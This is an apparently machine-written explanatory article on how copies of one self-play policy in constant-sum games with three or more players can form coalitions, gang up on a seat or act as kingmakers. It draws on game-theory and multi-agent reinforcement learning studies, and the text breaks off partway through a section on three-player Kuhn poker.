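# Coalitions and kingmaking among copies of one policy in constant-sum games with three or more players

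## What a fixed total settles with two players and leaves open with three

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total however the play goes. Chess is one, if a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and so is a poker game among friends, where every chip won is a chip somebody else lost. In chess, the fixed total makes the two players pure opponents, because one can gain only what the other loses. With three or more players, two can both gain at the expense of a third, which board-game players call ganging up. A player who can no longer win can also sometimes decide who does, which they call kingmaking. Both matter in machine learning because developers often train a game-playing program by having it play every seat, so the players who gang up and the player they gang up on are copies of the same policy.

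### Games, seats and copies

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players "or positions", each with a finite list of pure strategies (complete plans of play) and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of plans. A position is a seat, such as the third to act at a poker table, and is distinct from its occupant, since one program may occupy several seats. If u₁, u₂, …, uₙ are the payoffs of the seats, the game is constant-sum when u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ equals the same number C for every combination of plans, and zero-sum when C is 0. Theorists usually set the total at zero, because adding a constant to every player's payoff doesn't change anyone's incentives.

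In a symmetric game, all seats have the same options, and a seat's payoff depends only on what it and the others do, not on which seat it is. Poker with fixed seats is not symmetric, because the order of acting matters, but assigning the seats at random makes it so, as Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing Equal Share*. The natural benchmark in a symmetric game is the equal share, which is C/n for each of n seats when payoffs sum to C, or 0 in a zero-sum game.

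A player can use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. The payoff is then an average over the possible outcomes. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each seat, in which no seat can gain by changing only its own strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one, and that a symmetric game has one in which all seats play the same strategy. His theory assumes that each participant acts independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others", an assumption that matters a good deal once there are three seats.

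In machine learning, a policy is a rule that takes the information available to a seat and returns probabilities for its next action. In most current systems a neural network computes the policy, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Self-play means training a policy on games in which it, or earlier versions of it, also controls the other seats. In the simplest version, from Ge and colleagues, the learner keeps a single strategy and draws an action from it for every seat. It then works out which actions would have given the first seat a higher payoff, shifts the strategy towards them, and repeats the process. Pluribus, the six-player poker program of Brown and Sandholm (2019), developed the core of its strategy in a related way, starting from random play and improving against copies of itself, with no human games as input.

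A copy is an instance of the trained policy playing another seat with the same parameters. Copies share a way of playing, but they do not see each other's cards, and in the usual setup each copy's result is only its own seat's payoff.

### Two players

Let Δ stand for the change in a seat's average payoff when the players go from one way of playing to another. With two seats, and a total of C both before and after:

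Δu₁ + Δu₂ = C − C = 0

Δu₂ = −Δu₁

In a two-player constant-sum game, any gain for seat 2 is an equal loss for seat 1. If a copy started helping its opponent, its own payoff would fall, and training on that payoff would discourage that behavior.

The same algebra explains why an equilibrium strategy is so valuable in these games. Take an equilibrium in which seat 1 plays x and earns V, so that seat 2 earns C − V. By definition, seat 2 cannot get more than C − V against x, and since the total is fixed, seat 1 cannot get less than V. This holds against every opponent, including one who plays badly out of spite. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) states the result in its classical form, the minimax theorem: the most that seat 1 can guarantee itself equals the least to which seat 2 can hold it, and both equal V. If neither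 side has a built-in advantage, or if the players take turns having it, V is the equal share, and a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average.

Two-player zero-sum games also let each player choose an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the other has in mind. If seat 1 takes its strategy from one equilibrium and seat 2 from another, the pair is still an equilibrium. Nash called this property interchangeability and noted that all two-player zero-sum games have it.

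Two-player constant-sum games are almost ideal for self-play. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain that once self-play reaches equilibrium in such a game, the strategy holds up against any opponent it meets later, even though the policy has only played itself. Brown and Sandholm observe that every superhuman program for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker came from an attempt to approximate such an equilibrium.

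### Three players

With a third seat the first line of the algebra becomes

Δu₁ + Δu₂ + Δu₃ = 0

and there is no second line. The changes (0, −1, +1) satisfy the equation perfectly well: seat 1 moves a unit from seat 2 to seat 3 and keeps exactly what it had.

MacQueen and Wright describe a small game, Offense-Defense, in which this can happen. One player, the defender, either relaxes or defends. The two others, call them A and B, each attack either the defender or one another. Attacking a relaxed defender takes one unit from it. An attacker who goes for the other attacker while that one is busy with the defender takes one unit from him. If A and B attack each other, nothing changes hands, and a defender who defends always gets 0. (The original has a stake β where this version has one unit.)

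Suppose the defender relaxes while A and B attack each other. Everyone gets 0, and this is a Nash equilibrium. If A alone switches to attacking the defender, A gains one unit from the defender and loses one to B, who catches A from behind. A still gets 0, but the defender gets −1 and B gets +1. Equilibrium requires only that no player gain by switching alone, so it doesn't rule out this move, and A's payoff doesn't discourage it.

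If B also turns against the defender, the defender does worse, losing two units while A and B gain one each. MacQueen and Wright call this shortfall the strategy's vulnerability, which is its equilibrium payoff minus its payoff against the worst opponents under consideration.

In the two-player proof, the other player cannot gain by changing its play, so I cannot lose by the change. This inference fails with three players, because a change that gains the deviator nothing can still take a unit from one bystander and give it to the other. Equilibrium also tests only one player's change at a time, so it does not cover A and B changing together. The defender could have stayed safe in this game by defending all the time. But relaxing was also an equilibrium strategy, and if self-play had settled on it, no player would have had an incentive to change.

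With three players, equilibrium strategies are also no longer guaranteed to be interchangeable. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If three players each compute an equilibrium independently and play their part of it, their points will almost certainly not be evenly spaced.

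With three players, a fixed total rules out very little in principle. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) recalls a standard construction that makes any two-player game zero-sum by adding a dummy third player whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. Suppose two players get 1 each if they choose the same letter and nothing if they do not. With the dummy added, the total is zero in every outcome, but the first two still have a common interest in matching, and the dummy loses 2 whenever they do. Hughes and colleagues put the general point in terms of Pareto improvements, changes that make some players better off and none worse off. A zero-sum game has no Pareto improvements for all the players together, but it can have many for a subset of them.

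Few real games contain a dummy with no moves, but even without one, a player can sometimes shift payoff between the others without changing its own. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) gives an example from a four-card poker game, where the second player to act can shift chips from the first to the third without changing its own result. Self-play can still produce strong players without the guarantee, as Pluribus showed by beating elite professionals at six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm acknowledged that no theorem promised this, and they aimed to beat strong humans rather than to reach any particular equilibrium.

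### The voting game

Most of what follows from three seats shows up in a game with two choices and no hidden information. Each of three players picks 0 or 1, all at once. If all agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise each of the two in the majority gets ½ and the one in the minority loses 1. Ge and colleagues use it as their first example, and they credit von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, with using a three-player majority game to show how far three-player games differ from two-player ones. These are all eight outcomes:

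| Seat 1 picks | Seat 2 picks | Seat 3 picks | Payoff to seat 1 | Payoff to seat 2 | Payoff to seat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to zero and the game is symmetric, so the equal share is 0. Hughes and colleagues study the same game under the name Matching. In their version, each player gets ⅓ when all agree; otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each and the odd one out gets nothing. Multiplying those payoffs by three and subtracting one gives the table above.

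All three players picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who switches alone is in the minority and loses 1. All three picking 1 is another, for the same reason, and all three flipping a fair coin is a third. Each equilibrium gives every player an equal share, but none of these strategies guarantees that share. A player who always picks 0 loses 1 whenever the other two have settled on 1. A player who flips a coin against the same pair still loses ½ on average, and no strategy can guarantee a better average, because the other two can both pick the opposite of whichever number the player favors. Unlike the defender in Offense-Defense, no player here has a safe strategy. A newcomer's result depends heavily on which number the others are used to picking, which becomes important when self-play has settled on one.

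### Coalition, kingmaking, targeting, collusion

In everyday speech, people often confuse four words for what players do with this freedom. The words describe different behaviors, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of another.

A coalition, or alliance, is a group of two or more seats, but not all of them, whose joint play gives them more than they would get separately. For example, two voters who settle on 1 while the third keeps picking 0 form a coalition and each get ½ per round.

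Kingmaking is when a seat chooses which other seat does well, without lowering its own payoff. If seat 2 will pick 0 and seat 3 will pick 1, then seat 1 gets ½ whichever it picks, but its pick decides which of the other two also gets ½ and which loses 1.

Targeting means harming one seat rather than another, for gain or without loss. When A in Offense-Defense leaves B alone and attacks the relaxed defender, A is targeting the defender. This may also be kingmaking if A loses nothing and B gains, and it becomes part of a coalition if B joins in and both gain.

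Coalition, kingmaking and targeting can be identified from the payoffs, because they describe who gains and who loses. Collusion also depends on intent and on the rules. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* defines it as two or more parties "deliberately cooperating to the detriment of others", and *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) adds that the cooperation is covert and that most competitive games forbid it. Two people at an online poker table who tell each other their cards over the phone are colluding. But two players can act as a coalition without any communication or agreement, because their habits happen to fit together. This possibility is hard to dismiss with copies of one policy, since they all have the same habits.

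So the fixed total does not determine whether copies trained on such games come to favour some seats over others. The average score at a table full of copies cannot show this either, because with random seating each copy averages an equal share whatever the policy does. The effect of sharing parameters is also unclear. Two copies might coordinate more easily than two strangers because they have learned the same things. But if training credits each copy only with its own seat's payoff, it is not clear why a copy should treat another copy better than any other player.

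## How two seats can gain together, and why separate learners often fail to

In the voting game, any two players can gain at the third's expense, but the payoffs don't determine which two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied this problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) with an even simpler game. Each of three players secretly names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they form a couple and each gains ½, while the third loses 1. Otherwise, all three get 0.

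Three players with two choices each can produce eight outcomes, and six of them contain a couple. In the other two, the choices form a circle (1 names 2, 2 names 3, 3 names 1, or the reverse). Neither circle is a Nash equilibrium, because any player could gain ½ by naming the player that named it. Every outcome with a couple is a Nash equilibrium, because both members of the couple already have the highest possible payoff and the third player can't break them up.

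A player can't do well here without a partner, however cleverly it plays, and the rules offer no way to arrange one. The book's table of contents, reproduced by the Mathematical Association of America, lists this part of the analysis as "Necessity of 'understandings'".

### What a pair is worth

The value of a coalition, written v, is the largest total payoff its members can guarantee, even if everyone outside it works together against them. Two players who name each other collect 1 between them whatever the third does, so a pair has value 1. A single player has value −1, since the other two can always name each other. All three together have value 0.

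Suppose the players try to agree on payoffs x₁, x₂ and x₃ that no pair would want to walk away from. Each pair must then get at least the 1 that it could secure by itself:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1,  x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1,  x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3

0 ≥ 3

The second line adds up the three conditions, and the third uses the fact that the payoffs sum to zero. The conditions therefore require 0 ≥ 3, which is false, so no such agreement exists. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that are safe from every coalition, so the core of this game is empty.

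Suppose players 1 and 2 get ½ each while player 3 loses 1. If the players can also make side payments, player 3 can offer player 1 ¾ and keep ¼ for itself. Player 2, now left out, can offer player 3 an even split. That leaves out player 1, who can make a new offer, so the bidding can continue indefinitely.

The same three-line argument works for any three-player zero-sum game in which every pair can guarantee itself more than 0. The voting game qualifies if any two players can see a coin toss that is hidden from the third, because they can then guarantee a combined average of ½. Without the shared coin they can guarantee only 0.

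### Equilibria that a pair can't upset

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test, strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains while the other players keep theirs.

All three of the voting game's equilibria fail Aumann's test. If everyone picks 0, two players can move to 1 and get ½ each, and if everyone picks 1, two players can gain the same way by moving to 0. If everyone flips a coin, two players can agree to pick 1 instead. Each then gets ½ when the third picks 0 and nothing otherwise, or ¼ on average. A couple in the naming game passes the test, at least without side payments, because any pair that could break it up includes one of its members, who already gets the maximum of ½.

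One complaint about strong equilibrium is that it counts joint switches that the players involved would themselves abandon. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. But each would then want to switch back, since defecting is better whatever the other does. In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed coalition-proof equilibrium, which counts a joint switch only if no smaller group within the coalition would want to deviate from it in turn. Mutual defection meets this standard, but the voting game's equilibria still fail, because once two players have moved to 1 against a third who picks 0, neither gains by moving back.

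Both definitions describe which arrangements would survive if players could plan together. Learning programs usually can't. Each one adjusts its own play in response to its own payoffs, which is much closer to Nash's test than to Aumann's.

### Alliance dilemmas

Even two players who would both gain from an alliance may be afraid to enter it. Hughes and colleagues describe this with the standard notion of a social dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Write R for each player's payoff when both cooperate and P when both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a social dilemma if

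- R > P, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- R > S, so cooperating together beats cooperating alone;
- T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

The dilemma is strict if 2R > T + S also holds, meaning the two do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

A zero-sum game with three or more players contains an alliance dilemma if fixing the policies of all but two players leaves those two in a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues call a player with a fixed policy "stubborn".

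To estimate how common alliance dilemmas are, one study drew 1,000 random symmetric games, each with three players and two actions, 0 and 1. If all three players pick the same action, each gets ⅓. A player who alone picks 1 gets p, a player who alone picks 0 gets q, and in both cases the other two split the rest equally, with p and q drawn between 0 and 1. For each game, the study tried eleven fixed policies for one "stubborn" player, whose probability of picking 0 ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It found an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games, more often when the stubborn player was close to deterministic.

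The percentage can be checked by hand. If the stubborn player always picks 0, one of the remaining players gets the following:

| | The other picks 0 | The other picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| I pick 0 | ⅓ | (1 − p)/2 |
| I pick 1 | p | (1 − q)/2 |

If p and q are both below ⅓, standing alone is worse than an equal split. The two players would each get more than ⅓ by both picking 1, but a player who picks 1 alone gets only p. This is a fear dilemma, and it is always strict. If p and q are both above ⅓, the two do best by both staying at 0, but each can get p by switching to 1. This is a greed dilemma, and it is never strict. If one of the numbers is above ⅓ and the other below, no policy of the stubborn player creates a dilemma.

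The fear games fill ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9 of the possible values of p and q, and the greed games fill ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9. Together they fill 5/9, or about 56%, close to the 54% in the sample. The paper's 12% for strict dilemmas is almost certainly a share of all thousand games, although the wording suggests a share of the games with a dilemma. The exact share is 1/9, or about 11%, of all games, and one in five of the games with a dilemma.

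These games are very small, so we can't infer from them how often such dilemmas arise in poker or Diplomacy. But the count does suggest that the dilemmas aren't limited to a few hand-picked examples.

### Matching and Odd One Out

Two of these games are easy to play. Matching, the voting game with payoffs that add up to 1, has p = q = 0. Odd One Out has p = q = 1, so a player whose action differs from both others' takes the whole payoff. (The paper's main text gives different values of p and q, but the values here fit the rules and agree with its appendix.) The minority game of Ge and colleagues is Odd One Out with the payoffs rescaled so that the odd player wins 1 and the others lose ½ each.

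Here is what two learners face when a stubborn third player always picks 0:

| | Cooperating means | R | P | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | picking 1 | ½ | ⅓ | 0 | ½ |
| Odd One Out | picking 0 | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hughes and colleagues trained the two learners with policy gradients, a method that adjusts a policy's probabilities in the direction that raises its average payoff. In Matching, both learners ended up picking 0 along with the stubborn player, so each of the three got ⅓. If the two had allied on 1, each would have gotten ½, but they did so only if they started there.

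The reason is visible in the payoffs. Let a and b be the probabilities that learners A and B pick 1. A's average payoff is

½ab + ½(1 − a)b + ⅓(1 − a)(1 − b) = ½b + ⅓(1 − a)(1 − b)

If a goes up by a small amount, this changes at the rate −⅓(1 − b). That is negative unless B picks 1 with certainty. As long as there is any chance that B will stay at 0, A does better on average by staying there too, and the same goes for B. The two creep away from the alliance from almost any starting point. (If A and B are copies with shared parameters, the direction can depend on whose payoffs training credits, a question for a later section.)

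In Odd One Out, separate learners fail because each gains by leaving the matching to the other. Suppose learner A matches the stubborn player with probability m and learner B with probability n. A's payoff is ⅓mn + (1 − m)n, and raising m changes it at the rate −⅔n. So each learner gains by matching less, as long as the other sometimes matches. Learning moves both towards never matching, where the stubborn player is always the odd one out and both learners get nothing. If the two used the same probability and chose independently, their best plan would be to match three quarters of the time, for ⅜ each. Taking turns would give them ½ each, but they would need a way to agree on whose turn it was.

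In this game, small differences in starting point or learning rate also led to very different paths. This fits the formula, in which A's departure removes B's reason to depart. A slow learner can end up with a habit of matching that mostly benefits the other learner.

The appendix to the paper covers Odd One Out with three learners and no stubborn player. If the other two pick 0 with probabilities x and y, the gradient of a learner's payoff with respect to its own probability of picking 0 is ⅔(1 − x − y). All three picking 0 half the time is an unstable equilibrium. Otherwise one learner drifts to 0, another to 1, and the third to one side or the other. Two of them then share an action and lose every round to the odd one out. Each learner follows only its own payoff, though someone who saw only the scores might suspect favouritism.

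### Gifting

Matching and Odd One Out each last a single move. To test alliances that take time to build, Hughes and colleagues designed a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. After fifteen turns, no player has any chips of its own colour left, and whoever holds the most chips wins a payoff of 1, which is split if players tie for first place.

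If everyone discards, all three finish with nothing and get ⅓ each. This is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by deviating alone at any point in the game, including points that ordinary play would never reach. A gift only helps the recipient beat the giver. But if two players trade chips, they finish ahead of the third and get ½ each. Each would prefer to receive a chip and then break the deal.

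The separate learners used advantage actor-critic, a policy-gradient method in which a second output of the network estimates the expected payoff, so that training can reward actions that turn out better than expected. Each learner had its own network and parameters and learned from its own payoffs. The learners were seated at random in every episode, so none could rely on always going first. The results are averages over ten training runs from different random starting points.

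Early in training, the learners gave and discarded roughly at random, but they soon began discarding everything, which led to a three-way draw.

To test whether the learners could do better, the researchers replaced the second learner with a bot that always copied the first learner's actions. The bot therefore reliably returned gifts. The first learner discovered this and began to give, and the two reached a two-way draw while the third player lost. The third learner had at first learned to discard, but once it was going to lose anyway, its choices no longer affected its payoff and began to fluctuate at random.

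So the learners could join an alliance when a reliable partner was already available, but they couldn't establish one with another learner, because the first generous move helps only if the other side has already learned to return it. Hughes and colleagues concluded that multi-agent reinforcement learning can't create this kind of reciprocity from nothing, which is a strong claim to draw from one family of algorithms on a few small games. They are more careful in a footnote, where they acknowledge plenty of evidence that reinforcement learning ends up at the Nash equilibrium in social dilemmas, but no theoretical guarantee that it will.

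### Contracts

To fix this, they added contracts to the game. At every step, each player may submit an offer naming a partner, an action for that partner and an action the player promises in return. If two players submit matching offers, the contract is binding, and the software blocks any other action. The learners had to work out which contracts to propose, with the game's payoff as their only reward.

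In one experiment, two learners that could sign contracts consistently reached a two-way draw and shut out a third that could not. When all three could sign, their payoffs became erratic during training as they competed to be in the winning pair. They discarded less and signed more contracts. In 50 games after training, players who signed more giving contracts tended to finish with more chips.

A binding contract solves the problem of trust by force, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tried contracts that a player could break. A player who signed one had six steps to carry out the promised action and received a penalty of 1 if it didn't. These contracts were harder to learn to use. Early in training, the learners act almost randomly and often break their promises, so they learn that signing is bad before they learn how to keep a contract. To get around this, the researchers forced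 learners during training to propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time whenever two of them were free to sign. The learners first signed agreements to discard, and later agreements to give. Two-player alliances followed, with ½ for each partner and 0 for the third player. The learners gave less than they had under binding contracts, probably because some of the old fear and greed remained.

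These experiments used three separate learners, so they don't show what happens when one set of parameters plays all three seats, where a change to the policy changes every seat at once. The researchers also urge strong caution about their economic interpretation, in which contracts raise the "GDP" of the game.

### Alliances without contracts

*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of DeepMind's work, still reports that separate learners fail to cooperate and presents contracts as the solution. Other research has found cooperation without contracts, though some of that cooperation comes at a third party's expense.

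The clearest disagreement comes from simulated markets, where sellers who all charge high prices gain together at the buyers' expense, much like two players ganging up on a third. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as learners earning more than they would at the one-shot Nash equilibrium while a third party ends up worse off than it would be there. It draws on earlier experiments with Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. The sellers in those experiments settled on high prices and punished any seller who undercut them. They had no contract, but the threat of retaliation served the same purpose as the penalty in Gifting.

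However, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that a broad class of learning algorithms can't collude in such markets. In any game, these learners come to avoid almost completely any strategy that is always worse than some other strategy, then any that is always worse once those are removed, and so on. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this would rule out cooperation. They also prove that collusion can happen among learners that meet a weaker condition, which is doing about as well in the long run as they would have done by sticking to any single action throughout. So part of the disagreement is about the learning rule, and "separate learners fail to cooperate" is too broad a claim.

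Whether separate learners cooperate also depends on the game. Q-learners in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) played a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that is multiplied and shared out. They learned to contribute when the multiplier was 3.5 and not to when it was 1.5 or less. When the researchers added reputation, cooperation also appeared in the mixed-motive case. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows theoretically that Q-learners in self-play can learn to cooperate when the game is repeated. Repetition lets players respond to each other's earlier moves, which a single round of Matching doesn't allow.

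Another approach is to make a learner account for its partner's learning. In LOLA, a 2018 method, each agent considers how its actions will change its opponent's next policy update. Independent learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma kept defecting, but LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that this result surprised the researchers.

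But a learner that can shape its partner may exploit it instead of becoming its ally. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language-model agents on the same game. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of 1. A "shaper" paired with an ordinary learner first cooperated a lot, then cut back to a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and finally exploited it almost completely. The shaper averaged 3.96 and the opponent 0.1, which is less than the opponent would have received under mutual defection.

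In *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024), self-interested agents model one another while hunting stags worth 10 points each. Three agents near one stag could have caught it together for 10/3 points each, but one left to join a fourth agent on the far side of the map, and each pair caught a stag, earning 5 points per agent. The paper also describes an "alliance of the disadvantaged" in a version where one agent would get 6 of the 10 points from a three-way hunt and its partners would get 2 each.

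### Teams that form when rewards are shared in training

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) reports the most relevant of these experiments for a table of copies, which Baker ran at OpenAI. He trained policies by self-play, mixing in some older versions, so the agents were largely copies of one another. In every training episode he divided the agents into random groups whose members shared part of their rewards. Each agent got a noisy reading of who was sharing with whom, and some readings were much noisier than others. An agent unsure which others shared its rewards had a reason to watch how they behaved and respond accordingly. At test time Baker removed the sharing and the uncertainty, so every agent played for itself.

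One of his games, Prisoner's Buddy, is close to the naming game. Five agents each choose another agent or sit out. Two agents who choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Agents trained selfishly formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with random sharing paired up, and most of these pairs lasted until the end of the episode, even though a third agent could try to tempt a partner away.

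In a second game, Oasis, three simulated agents can attack each other and compete for food that can keep only two of them alive. In the selfish runs, deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three. With random sharing and uncertainty in training, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent, which suggests that the other two had ganged up on it. Nobody had told them which one to exclude. These alliances took millions of episodes to appear and were still imperfect, since agents trained in fixed teams of two and one controlled the food more reliably.

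Baker's selfish baseline agents also came from self-play and still failed to form teams, so sharing a policy was not enough in these games. Pairs appeared only after training had sometimes rewarded agents for one another's success. Uncertainty about the teams also helped. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and everyone knew the teams for certain, presumably because agents had no need to watch how others behaved.

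Baker's two games, the markets, the stag hunts and the Prisoner's Dilemma are not constant-sum. Their players can gain as a group by cooperating, whereas in Gifting somebody has to lose, so none of these contract-free results directly contradicts the Gifting experiment. A closer test would be So Long Sucker, a four-player game of temporary alliances and betrayals that John Nash and three colleagues devised. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) released a software framework for training agents on it.

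### Alliances that need no trust

Some alliances in constant-sum games don't involve a dilemma. In a Colonel Blotto game, players divide limited budgets over several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. In the coalitional version, two players fight a common adversary in separate sets of contests, and one can give part of its budget to the other before the adversary decides how to split its own.

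A player can gain by giving part of its budget to another player, because the adversary reacts to the transfer and may move enough of its own budget away from the giver's contests to more than make up for the loss. The recipient may gain as well. Unlike a player who gives away a chip in Gifting, the giver doesn't depend on a promise of something in return. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) studies whether transfers that help both players still exist when part of the budget is lost in the transfer.

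The players don't need precise information either. In *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026) analyse the related General Lotto game when the allies know either the adversary's budget or each other's only up to a multiplicative factor. However large the uncertainty, some games have a transfer that benefits both allies in every case they consider possible, and these games are more than isolated exceptions.

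Both papers work out when a good transfer exists, but not whether a learner would find it. The obstacle in Gifting would be smaller here, though, because a donor that tried such a transfer could see its own payoff go up without waiting for its ally to reciprocate.

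## Kingmaking: when a seat decides between two others at no cost to itself

In a Blotto alliance, a player gives away part of its budget because doing so leaves it better off. A seat can also help another without gaining or losing anything. Its payoff then gives it no reason to prefer one of the others, and the outcome may depend on whim, habit, or the order in which a program lists its moves.

### An exact definition

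Hold fixed how everyone else will play, and suppose seat 1 can choose between two actions. Write Δu for the change in a seat's payoff if seat 1 takes the second action instead of the first. In a constant-sum game with three seats, seat 1 is a kingmaker if

Δu₁ = 0  and  Δu₂ = −Δu₃ ≠ 0

With only two seats, Δu₁ = 0 would force Δu₂ = 0 as well, so chess has no kingmakers.

In a coalition, the helper gains too. In a sacrifice, the helper pays for the help. The voting game contains all three:

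| | How the others play | What seat 1 does | Δu₁ | Δu₂ | Δu₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingmaking | Seat 2 picks 0, seat 3 picks 1 | Switches from 1 to 0 | 0 | +1½ | −1½ |
| Coalition | All three have been picking 0 | Switches to 1 together with seat 2 | +½ | +½ | −1 |
| Sacrifice | All three have been picking 0 | Switches to 1 alone | −1 | +½ | +½ |

Whether a seat can choose between two others without lowering its own payoff depends on how the others play. In the first row, if seat 2 had also picked 1, seat 1 would have lost one unit by picking 0. It also depends on which payoffs count, since a favour that doesn't lower a seat's payoff in this hand may be returned in the next, making the two players a coalition over both hands.

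The definition doesn't mention motives, which are hard to infer from play. *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006) points out that observers generally can't tell a player's preference from indifference, because a tie-breaking habit could explain any choice it makes. A seat that favours seat 3 every time may want seat 3 to win, or it may always take the first move on its list.

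### Gladiators and duellists

Three gladiators have strengths 3, 4 and 5. On each turn, one of them must attack another. The weaker one dies, and the stronger one loses as much strength as the weaker one had. The last one standing wins.

Whoever survives the first fight has a strength of at most 2 (5 − 3 = 2, 5 − 4 = 1 and 4 − 3 = 1). The gladiator who stayed out of it still has at least 3, so he wins the second fight. The one who moves first is always in the first fight and therefore can't win, but he chooses the winner by choosing whom to attack:

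| Who moves first | Attacks | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |

Strength doesn't help the first mover, and a gladiator of strength 3 can win if the other two fight each other.

The same thing happens in a duel between three perfect shots, A, B and C, who sit in a circle and take turns in that order. Each must fire at a living opponent. If A shoots B, it is C's turn and C shoots A. If A shoots C, B shoots A. So A dies either way and only chooses who survives. (If A could fire into the air, this would no longer hold, since A would rather pass the problem on to B.)

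Give the survivor a payoff of 1 and the others 0, and let p be the probability that A shoots B. The payoffs are then

u_A = 0,  u_B = 1 − p,  u_C = p

Every value of p is part of a Nash equilibrium, since A can't do better by changing p and the others have only one target left when their turn comes.

Now suppose that all three are copies of one policy that has learned to aim at the neighbour on its left, who shoots next. A shoots B, C shoots A, and C wins every time. If the policy had learned to aim right, B would win every time. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that A was deliberately helping C, but A gets the same payoff whether B or C wins. If the copies drew lots for who fires first, each would win a third of the games under either habit, and their average scores would be equal.

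A is indifferent between its opponents only as long as neither offers it anything in return. If A could talk to them, it could agree to use its shot to help whichever one made the better offer. In games that allow draws, a player who can no longer win can demand a draw from the two leaders by threatening that if either refuses, it will hand the game to the other.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

The kingmaker in the duel has already lost, but Szafron and colleagues' analysis of a poker game shows that a player can have the same power in ordinary play, while still able to win the hand.

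The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Starting with player 1, each player checks (adds nothing) or bets one chip, until someone bets. Each of the others in turn must then call (add one chip) or fold. The highest card among the players who haven't folded wins the pot.

A strategy for all three players consists of 48 probabilities, because each player may hold any of four cards in any of four betting situations. Szafron and colleagues first fixed 21 of these by ruling out obvious mistakes, such as calling with the 1 or folding the 4. They worked out the rest by examining the solutions that an equilibrium-finding program produced from different random starting points, then proved that the resulting strategies are equilibria. The proof does not show whether the game has other equilibria.

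The family has several branches. Here is one of the simplest, in which a single number b, between 0 and ¼, sets how often Player 2 bets:

- Player 1 always checks at first. It later calls any bet with the 4. With the 3, it calls half the time if Player 2 bet and Player 3 folded, and folds if Player 3 bet.
- Player 2, after Player 1's check, bets the 1 with probability b, the 2 with probability b and the 4 with probability 4b. It never bets the 3. If Player 3 then bets and Player 1 folds, Player 2 calls with the 3 with probability (1 + 3b)/2.
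- Player 3, after two checks, always bets the 4, bets the 2 half the time and otherwise checks. It calls a bet from Player 2 only with the 4.

(If Player 1 did bet, Player 2 would call with the 3 half the time, which is enough to discourage it.)

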